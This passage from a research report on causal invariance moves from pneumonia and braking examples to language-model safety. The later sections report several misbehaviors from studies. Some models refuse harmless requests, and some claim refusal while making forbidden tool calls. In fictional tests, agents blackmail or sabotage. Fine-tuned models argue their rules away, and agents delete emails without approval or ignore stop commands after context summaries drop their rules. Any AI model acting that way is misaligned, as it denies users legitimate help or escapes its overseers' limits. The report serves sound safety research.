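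Pearl and Bareinboim define the problem formally in the same way. A result is not transportable if two models can both fit the diagram and all the data but give different answers. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports a complete procedure for causal effects, which produces a formula whenever one exists. If it finds none, the team needs to run a new experiment or make a further assumption, for example that two causes do not interact.

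An approximate answer can be enough to decide whether to keep a constraint. Even if 30% of severe cases died, there would be 24.4 deaths per 100 patients in intensive care, compared with 32.8 at home if the home death rates still apply. The hospital should keep the practice in either case.

The weak point is the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a causal graph for one population. If the team forgets that the ventilators might matter, the formula gives 8.4%, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

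### Searching for causes in several environments

When nobody can draw the graph with confidence, data from several environments may help. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from causal invariance, the fact that an outcome's direct causes predict it in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing changes the outcome's own mechanism. Other predictors may work well in one environment and badly in another.

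Invariant causal prediction tests, for every subset of the possible predictors, whether the relationship with the outcome is the same in all environments, including the size of the remaining errors. It reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose researchers want to predict how ill patients are from the level of infection, which is a cause, and from the number of tests doctors order, which is an effect. All three are measured from their averages. Severity equals the infection level plus random variation with a variance of 1, in both hospitals. The number of tests equals severity plus variation in doctors' habits, with a variance of 0.5 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. Infection levels vary more in B, with a variance of 3 compared with 1 in A. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

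| Predictors | Hospital A: coefficients / error variance | Hospital B: coefficients / error variance | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 2 | – / 4 | No |
| Infection | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Yes |
| Tests | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.8 | No |
| Infection, tests | 0.33, 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.5 | No |

Only infection passes, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. The number of tests predicts severity more accurately in both hospitals, but its relationship to severity isn't stable.

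If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method has at most a 5% chance of reporting a variable that isn't a cause. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, it contains every reported variable, since the method reports only variables that appear in every subset that passed.

However, the method can miss causes. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the method identifies no causes. The same happens with several environments if their differences don't affect the outcome. If hospitals A and B had the same infection levels and differed only in doctors' habits, severity would vary equally in both, so the empty subset would pass and infection would drop out of the result.

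For a safety constraint, missing a cause is often the more dangerous error. If engineers collected all their braking data on dry roads, the method could not identify grip as a cause of stopping distance. They might then write a rule that depends only on speed, like the 25 m rule, which fails in the rain. If the method lists few or no causes, there may still be others that the data did not identify.

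The asthma rule shows why how environments differ matters more than how many there are. If a thousand hospitals all sent asthma patients to intensive care, asthma would predict survival in all of them, and the relationship could pass every test. Data from a few hospitals that treated asthma patients differently would reveal the problem. Constraints that everyone follows are therefore the hardest to evaluate from data.

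Testing every subset is also slow, because the 46 features in the pneumonia dataset have about 70 trillion subsets. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) objects that researchers can seldom check a causal finding using the data at hand, so they may not know whether to trust it. The guarantee depends on the assumption that nothing changed the outcome's mechanism.

### Causal ancestors and bisimulation

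Stopping distance and pneumonia deaths are single outcomes, but an agent has to predict costs and rewards many steps ahead. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) extend the method to this case in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block MDP, a hidden state determines what happens, and the agent receives observations of that state, such as camera images. The environments they consider have the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, and differ only in their observations. Each observation must also be enough to identify the hidden state.

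For their main theorem, they also assume that variables at one step affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next, and that each environment arises from an intervention on a single observed variable. They then take the variables that determine the reward, along with all their direct and indirect causes. They prove that an agent can discard everything else in every environment of the family without losing information about future rewards.

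The direct causes of the current reward are not enough to predict future rewards. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but prediction also requires their velocities, because these determine the next position and angle.

The theorem also holds when a safety cost replaces the reward. For the car, a collision depends on the gap, the next gap depends on the present gap and speed, and the next speed depends on the present speed and grip. The agent must therefore track the gap, speed and grip, but can ignore the paint color. If the agent doesn't observe grip, rain changes the dynamics and the environments no longer belong to the same family.

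Zhang and colleagues show that keeping only these causal ancestors groups together bisimilar observations. Invariant causal prediction offers a way to find, from data, the differences that bisimulation defines as irrelevant. The causal result also covers untested environments in the family, whereas a team using a bisimulation distance has to compute it for each new environment.

The two methods don't always discard the same amount. Suppose that above a certain level of grip, the car's brakes, rather than the road, limit how fast it can stop. Dry asphalt and an even grippier surface are then bisimilar, but grip is still a causal ancestor, so the causal method keeps the difference. Keeping such a variable is safe but may slow learning.

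In their simplest experiment, Zhang and colleagues used three variables, one of which was irrelevant to predicting the others. After training on three environments, their method discarded this variable, and its error did not increase when they forced the variable to new values, while the error of an ordinary regression grew without limit.

They then tested a neural version on a simulated running robot, with two background colors for training and two new ones for evaluation. It predicted the robot's movements better than an ordinary model trained on the same two environments. It could not separate the background from the dynamics with only one training environment. Its errors increased with new camera angles, but more slowly than those of the other methods.

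In the last test, they added copies of the state variables to CartPole, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in evaluation. They also added noise to the real variables to make the agent more likely to rely on the copies. Performance fell much less between training and evaluation than with the other methods.

All these changes were superficial, like the changing colors and videos in SAIR's tests, so the experiments don't show whether the method would detect a relevant change. None of them involved a safety cost.

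### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of variables to choose from, but a camera supplies millions of pixels. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which lets a neural network construct its own features φ. It looks for features on which the same predictor w is the best possible one in every environment e:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), where w minimizes Rₑ(w ∘ φ) in every environment

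Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so researchers fix the predictor and add a penalty that grows with how much adjusting the predictor could reduce the error in each environment.

In the two-hospital example, the best coefficient is 0.8 at both hospitals for the number of tests and 1 at both for infection, so both features meet the requirement. Invariant risk minimization then picks the number of tests because its total error is lower (1.2, compared with 2 for infection). This is the wrong variable, and invariant causal prediction had rejected it because the size of its errors differed between the hospitals. At a third hospital with infection levels like those in A, but where doctors order tests haphazardly (a variance of 20), the average squared error would be about 12.9 for tests and 1 for infection.

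A third training hospital with a different coefficient would prevent this particular mistake, but the method has other problems. Zhang and colleagues used it as a comparison on the running robot and found that its error started high and fell very slowly, and that the method was "very brittle to tune in practice".

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) had more success with the same penalty in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They infer a reward from demonstrations by several experts who pursue the same goal with different preferences. If most experts take the same route, an ordinary method may treat that route as part of the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues treat each expert's demonstrations as a separate environment and penalize features of the reward that fit some experts better than others. In a grid world, the ordinary method rewarded the demonstrated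 routes, while the penalized reward better reflected the shared goal.

They also learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, then changed the robots' physical properties and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table shows the average true reward after they changed the body mass, for one of their three learning algorithms. The smoothness penalty is a common alternative that does not use causal ideas.

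| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

With the other two algorithms, the invariance penalty gave the highest average for all five robots, but the results varied widely between runs, and for some robots the smoothness penalty produced most of the gain. The researchers also tuned the strength of the penalty separately for each robot. They call this need for tuning the method's main limitation, and it is a serious one for a team that can't test different strengths in the target environment. They add that causally invariant features can be overly conservative. For a constraint, that could mean discarding a useful warning sign because it is less reliable in some environments than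 in others.

### What a robust agent must have learned

These methods try to build causal knowledge into a system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that performs well enough under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better the agent performs, the more accurate this model has to be, and for an optimal agent it is exact.

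We can see why this is plausible from the invented death rates. Intensive care prevents 30 deaths per 100 severe cases and 2 per 100 mild ones. Suppose an agent allocates beds in many hospitals that differ in their patients and in the other uses for a bed. If a hospital's pneumonia cases are all severe, the agent should give the beds to other patients once that would save more than 30 lives per 100 beds. The threshold falls to 2 if the cases are all mild. If the agent decides correctly in every hospital, an observer can work out both numbers from the points where its decisions change. These numbers are the causal effects of intensive care, so the agent's behavior must in some way contain them. An agent that relied on the raw records would conclude that intensive care was harmful.

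This result supports the use of causal invariance, but it gives limited reassurance about a particular system. It applies to agents that are already robust, and good results under a few familiar changes don't show that an agent is robust. An agent also needs to model only what matters for its own objective, so a delivery robot could be very robust at delivering parcels without learning that a blocked fire exit is dangerous. Even an agent that knows what a constraint prevents may not act on that knowledge.

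Later work extends this research. Richens, Everitt and two colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents able to achieve a wide range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) examines what an agent needs to make decisions under uncertainty.

### Hidden causes and changed mechanisms

The pneumonia data did not record treatment, the cause that mattered most. Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases in which no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its predictors. If treatment varies between hospitals, every subset of the recorded variables may fail the test. That would at least warn the researchers that something is missing, but they would get no such warning if treatment hardly varied.

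Sometimes other measurements can stand in for the missing cause. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses such proxies to learn from existing records, and report 65% more reward when hidden factors were present. Another of their algorithms infers the hidden factor from the agent's recent experience, and it closed the entire gap between a standard agent and an ideal comparison agent. These results are encouraging, but they come from small, purpose-built test environments in which the researchers decided what was hidden and what could reveal it.

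They also added misleading features to three versions of CartPole. Their causal algorithm eliminated at least 99.8% of the resulting loss in performance, but it was designed to ignore these features. The experiment therefore confirms that an agent does better without misleading features, but doesn't show how it would identify them in an unfamiliar environment.

A change in the mechanism is harder to handle. No analysis of hospital data from before the pandemic could have shown how often COVID-19 would cause a fever. Invariant causal prediction assumes that such changes do not occur, and a selection diagram can only mark where they might. The remedy is to collect data in the target environment.

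A causal graph shows which data to collect. The hospital with the older ventilators needs to monitor the death rate among severe cases in intensive care, rather than its overall death rate, which also depends on how ill its patients are. Among the first 30 severe cases, it should expect about three deaths if the old rate of 10% still applies and about nine if the rate is 30%, so it could detect a difference this large fairly soon.

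## Language-model refusals that follow wording instead of risk

The pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of safety because its records contained a misleading pattern. A language model can treat the word "kill" as a sign of danger for much the same reason. Its developer trains it on examples to refuse harmful requests, then relies on it to refuse correctly in wordings, languages and settings that the examples didn't cover. The model wrongly keeps the constraint inherited from training when it refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, and wrongly drops it when it refuses a harmful request in English but fulfills the same request in another language or once it has tools.

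### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

*XSTest* (2023) measures needless refusals with 250 handwritten questions that are safe but sound unsafe, 25 for each of ten types. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a test suite that includes these questions, some contain a word that also has a dangerous meaning. Others use the dangerous meaning but apply it to a safe target, such as garden weeds.

A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions in XSTest, so the test also includes 200 unsafe ones that differ from them as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

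OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, uses language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound harmful, and other models to filter out any that remain unsafe. This produces many more prompts than writing them by hand would, but the labels depend on models that may misjudge the same cases as the model under test. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), Mistral-7B refused only 1.33% of 913 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. This low rate doesn't establish good judgment, because a model that never refuses would score 0%.

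The first scores on both benchmarks are for models that developers have since replaced. Refusal rates vary widely among newer models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 runs on benign prompts (12 prompts, five runs each) and all 60 on borderline ones. Across all risk levels, Mistral Large 3 refused one of 180 runs and DeepSeek R1 refused none.

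Anthropic may have deliberately accepted needless refusals in biology. If one harmful answer could cause a disaster, the threshold rule favors refusing even requests that are very probably harmless. But Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts at nearly the same rate as borderline ones, and a model that refuses almost nothing doesn't distinguish them either. Amazon Nova Pro refused in at most 0.6% of runs under each of four prompt framings, but in 86.7% under a fifth. Unless the fifth framing made the requests much riskier, these refusals depended more on framing than on risk.

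### How a model learns the wrong cue

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for misplaced behavior. The tool has a language model write prompts that combine features such as topic and tone, then favors the features that led to the worst responses. In one case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a function named purchaseVoucher that worked like an existing function for listing invoices. The model refused and called the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal".

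When the tool searched for needless refusals, all 75 of its final prompts triggered them in Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search found failures, not how often users encounter them. Across the retested failures, including needless refusals, small changes in phrasing reduced the failure rate only slightly. The models were therefore probably reacting to broad features, such as financial vocabulary, rather than to exact phrases.

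Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to the way developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behavior. Suppose the batch that teaches refusal often mentions invoices and payments, and the other batches seldom do. A model that refuses whenever money comes up then fits the data nearly as well as one that refuses to help with fraud. The researchers traced several failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to such patterns.

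In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) show with a controlled experiment that the form of the training answers matters too. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. A normal answer to a harmful request opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered the safe questions in XSTest and the harmful requests in another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

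| Training answers to harmful requests | Safe questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

The model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon with the normal format, but with reasons alone it gave instructions and still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim conclude that the model associates the stock phrase with surface features of the requests because the phrase is the same whatever the request is about. A reason that names the harmful action gives the model something more relevant to learn from.

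Compared with the normal format, training on reasons alone led the model to answer 32 more of every 100 safe questions, but also 4 more of every 100 harmful requests. If the two kinds were equally common, the change would be worthwhile as long as one harmful answer was less than eight times as bad as a needless refusal. If it was 1,000 times as bad, safe questions would have to outnumber harmful ones by more than 125 to 1 for the change to be worthwhile. On a second set of harmful requests, AdvBench, the rate stayed at 2%, so the true increase in harmful answers may be smaller.

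### Harmful requests in other languages

Models often refuse less reliably in languages with little training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) cites earlier research that found this weakness in GPT-4. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm. That study relied on human annotators to settle disagreements with an automated judge.

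*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested whether models refuse less in some languages because they understand those languages poorly. It measured responses to harmful and harmless requests separately. In languages with less data, models often answered the harmful requests while still answering the harmless ones, so the failure was specific to refusal. The models' internal states also still distinguished the two kinds of request, in several cases even where the model seldom refused. On this account, the models' internal states represent the harm, but the signal is weaker and often fails to trigger a refusal.

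*Minionese* (2026), by contrast, found that in some low-resource languages, the model's internal representation of harmful content has almost nothing in common with the one for English. If the model already represents the harm, a developer needs to strengthen the link between that representation and refusal; otherwise, the developer has to train the model to recognize harmful content in each language. Both accounts could be true of different models or languages, so a developer should measure the representation in the language concerned before choosing a repair.

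### From chat answers to tool calls

An agent can cause harm by calling a tool, such as a function that transfers money or retrieves a patient's record. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse to make such calls. They wrote matching chat and tool-use versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe calls, such as those that requested protected data or skipped a required approval.

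They tested five open-weight models on 384 matched sets each. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused in chat, and how many of those led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. The "all instructions" column also includes instructions that encouraged tool use.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all instructions | Unsafe call, neutral instructions | Unsafe call, safety reminder |
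|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It looks safest in the "all instructions" column because it rarely acted, and its unsafe rate could rise if a developer trained it to use tools more readily. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because the agent versions of the requests named specific tools, which changed the wording.

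Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same problem in six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even with a safety reminder, 219 of about 4,500 runs on harmful scenarios combined a refusal in the final text with a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. Most of these scenarios used adversarial framing, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used plain harmful requests and open-weight models. It found that 33.6% of the models' harmful calls came in the same turn as a genuine refusal in words, so a test that checked only the text would count those turns as safe.

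Gaps in the training data probably explain much of why models refuse based on wording instead of risk. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the environments in which Anthropic trained Claude 4 to be harmless were chats without tools. In a later experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to such environments. The users' requests stayed the same and never required the tools, yet the model improved faster on tests of agents facing ethical dilemmas, by a small but significant amount.

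Refusals trained on text alone sometimes carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* fine-tuned models on written refusals without any tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also refused when using tools, and the training didn't disrupt the harmless behavior tested. But the same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to every model, and the experiment was a pilot with a single training run for each combination. A developer would therefore have to test the tool calls directly.

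### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

If a model can detect harm without refusing, harm detection and refusal must be at least partly separate inside it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this separation. Researchers can find a "direction" for harmfulness by averaging a model's embeddings, its internal lists of numbers, over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference. They can find a direction for refusal in a similar way. They can then add a direction to the model's internal numbers, which is called steering, to see how it affects the output.

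The model's internal states grouped requests by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, but by whether the model would refuse at the end of the full prompt, a few formatting tokens later. A model could therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

In a further test, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a natural start to a refusal. In comments on their LessWrong post about the paper, the researchers accept that the refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

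Later studies support the separation but suggest that what refusal draws on varies by model. In Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indic languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal drew specifically on the harm signal in two of four models, with causal evidence in only one of them. In a third model, refusal drew on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

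The separation explains only part of the failure with tools. Gupta and colleagues found that in four of their five models, the refusal signal was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Stronger steering nearly eliminated unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output.

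Reading the harm signal directly may be more useful. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe content. The signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so the detector could still work even after a model stops refusing them.

### Training on the reasons for rules

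Training a model on the reasons for a rule might help it apply the rule correctly in cases the training examples don't cover. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models trained only on labeled answers have to infer the rule from the examples and often get its boundary wrong. OpenAI put the text of its safety rules in the prompt, had a model reason about them before answering, and then trained on the reasoning and answers with the rules removed. It followed this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that was given the rules. The resulting model, o1, gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer of XSTest's safe questions. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

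In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that training works better when it includes the reasons for good behavior. They used fictional scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both datasets showed good behavior, so the reasoning probably made the difference, although the prompts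 used to generate the reasoning may have improved the answers in other ways.

Conversations in which Claude advised *users* about ethical dilemmas worked just as well with a small fraction of the data. They contained no agents or tools, so close resemblance to the test can't explain the improvement.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the reasons a model is taught for a set of preferences can determine how it generalizes from examples that fit more than one reason. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by loyalty to American products. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on political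 questions.

They also compared three versions of a rulebook with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added reasons, and the third added detailed subrules of the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misbehavior in tests with agents. They also reduced how often a model reinterpreted its rules to justify a harmful action, and reasons had the larger effect. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with reasons.

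Examples of good behavior may not be enough without explained rules. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action. The model did better on questions close to the documents, but in realistic tests it behaved much like a copy trained on stories of misbehaving AI. The documents sometimes explained the AI systems' choices, but they didn't teach a set of rules, and no safety training followed. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories combined with documents about the constitution.

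### When a model argues a rule away

A model that can reason about a rule's purpose can also conclude that the rule doesn't apply. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this by training copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarding them for breaking it with harmful answers to requests in one particular format.

The original model's rate of harmful answers in that format rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The copies trained on a constitution reached 60% by then and about the same level as the original after 120 steps. In these copies, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the model's rules didn't cover the request, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". Such an argument preceded 34% of the original model's harmful answers, which often came with no justification at all.

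The constitutions came in three versions with the same rules. One gave no reasons for them, another said they bound the model because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from America's interests. Which version the model was trained on made little difference to its harmful answers or its excuses. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but they did not reward models for breaking the rules. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would withstand such rewards. The experiment was also limited to one small model and one run of constitution training per version.

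The type of reason may also matter. In the third version, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That gives the model a motive to obey the rule but doesn't help it decide whether a small knife counts as a weapon. The most effective reasons in Kim and Kim's experiment included the requested action and what made it harmful. Such reasons help a model recognize when a reworded request is still dangerous. Khursheed and colleagues did not test whether a model would still follow a reason of this kind when rewarded for ignoring it.

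*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A genuine norm excludes some considerations altogether, so a salesperson who must disclose a defect may not weigh disclosure against the profit from a sale. The paper argues that training by reward only penalizes violations, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. It concludes that only norms enforced outside the training rewards, and beyond the model's control, would avoid this problem.

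Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the program as without it. But with neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The program doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so that reasoning can't override its rules. It can still apply a rule where none is needed. Its definitions of forbidden actions matched 147 of 3,887 runs in which the user had asked only for permitted data.

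## A company rule lost when an AI agent's history is summarized

Companies give AI agents some rules as ordinary text, in a policy document, a saved memory or an early message. A model can follow such a rule only while the text is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Rules coded into a program that blocks tool calls, and norms the model learned in training, don't depend on the window. When a long job nears the window's limit, the software running the agent uses context compaction. Usually a model writes a short summary of the history, which replaces the original in the window. Coding agents typically do this when the window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

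*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. A user asks it to send a draft contract to an external lawyer, and the agent refuses and sends the message to someone inside the company instead. It then reads files and calls tools until its history grows too long and is summarized. The summary describes the state of the task but omits the rule. When the user repeats the request, the agent emails the contract to the lawyer. The constraint was wrongly dropped, because only the text given to the model has changed, while the company, the lawyer and the risk of a leak are the same as before.

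Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported a similar failure in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. This worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction", as Yue wrote in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog. The agent also kept running commands after Yue repeatedly told it to stop. A lost instruction can't explain that, so something else probably went wrong too.

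### Violations before and after a summary

Chen measures the damage as a difference between two probabilities for the same request:

decay = P(violation | summary, request) − P(violation | full history, request)

The experiment used nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that conflicted with it. Chen ran seven models three times on each task under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. A program checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect, such as sending something to a recipient outside the company.

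With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one summary, the violation rate was 30%. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 but 0% for GLM-5.1. When the models had never received the rule, it was 47%.

The violations came from episodes in which the summary had lost the rule. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include some episodes from the paper's adversarial tests. Chen also had three other models judge 81 episodes by majority vote. The rule was missing from 63 of the summaries, and agents broke it in 40% of those episodes and in none of the others. The violation rate across all 81 was therefore 63/81 × 40% ≈ 31%, close to the overall rate.

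The table shows the increase in violations for each rule.

| Rule | Kind | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company-specific | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company-specific | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company-specific | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | Company-specific | 43 |
| Use only the approved server region | Company-specific | 33 |
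| Don't delete production data | General safety | 14 |
| Don't read secret access keys | General safety | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | General safety | 0 |
| Don't disable audit logging | General safety | 0 |

The average increase was 50 points for the company-specific rules and 6 for the general ones. Chen attributes the difference to models often refusing the most dangerous actions even without a written rule. A model wouldn't learn from its training that a particular company forbids spending $101. A safety test that covers only general norms could therefore miss most of the problem.

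Where the rule appears also affects how often it is broken. In a test with three models and the five company-specific rules, violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software didn't summarize.

A similar distinction exists in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to its documentation, a project's main instruction file reloads after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the message history when the agent opens those files, so they are summarized with everything else. Anthropic recommends moving any rule that must persist to the main file.

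### Deletion or length

Language models can also overlook a rule that is still present in a long text, so Chen had to separate the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an unsummarized history of 5,900 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary.

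In another test, Chen gave agents summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53% of runs with DeepSeek's summaries but 7% with its own. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. A company that tests only the model making the decisions could therefore get a misleading result if another model writes the summaries.

The length control used one model and a short history. In longer histories, agents can act unsafely even when the rule is still present. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, separated rules from later tasks with long stretches of harmless dialogue. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in the earlier history, but in 1.0% when the current request repeated it. Keeping a rule in the history is therefore not always enough, and it may also need to appear near the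 request it governs.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the effect of deletion by separately varying the pressure to finish, whether the summary omitted the limits on the agent's authority, and whether a forbidden action was available. In the main study, agents took forbidden actions in 55% of runs when the limits were missing and such an action was available. Neither condition alone caused many violations. A lost rule can therefore go unnoticed until a later request gives the agent a chance to break it.

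In four of the domains, agents violated the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when the summary kept them. The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so the 87% figure measures how often agents break a rule after it is lost, not how often ordinary summaries omit one.

### How often ordinary summaries lose rules

*Governance Decay* is a single preprint, and its summaries had to be very short. As Chen reduced the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure of 30% is therefore likely too high for systems that allow longer summaries. But repeated summarizing increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds in Chen's test.

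Two independent studies also found that rules get lost, but at very different rates. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summarizing methods they tested kept an average of 17% of these constraints. They also repeated Yue's inbox task 100 times with a smaller open-weight model. The model deleted nothing before its history was summarized, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

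Salle and colleagues used stronger models and let them work until their histories reached 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. One programming benchmark began with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth about two, although the summarizing prompt included an explicit request for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Cheating began before the first summary, so the experiment can't show that losing the rules caused it.

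The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the next summary kept 81% of users' constraints. The difference from Wang and colleagues' 17% is probably due partly to the kind of constraint. Summaries lost only 6% of requirements for what to build, the largest group, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature requirement from its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

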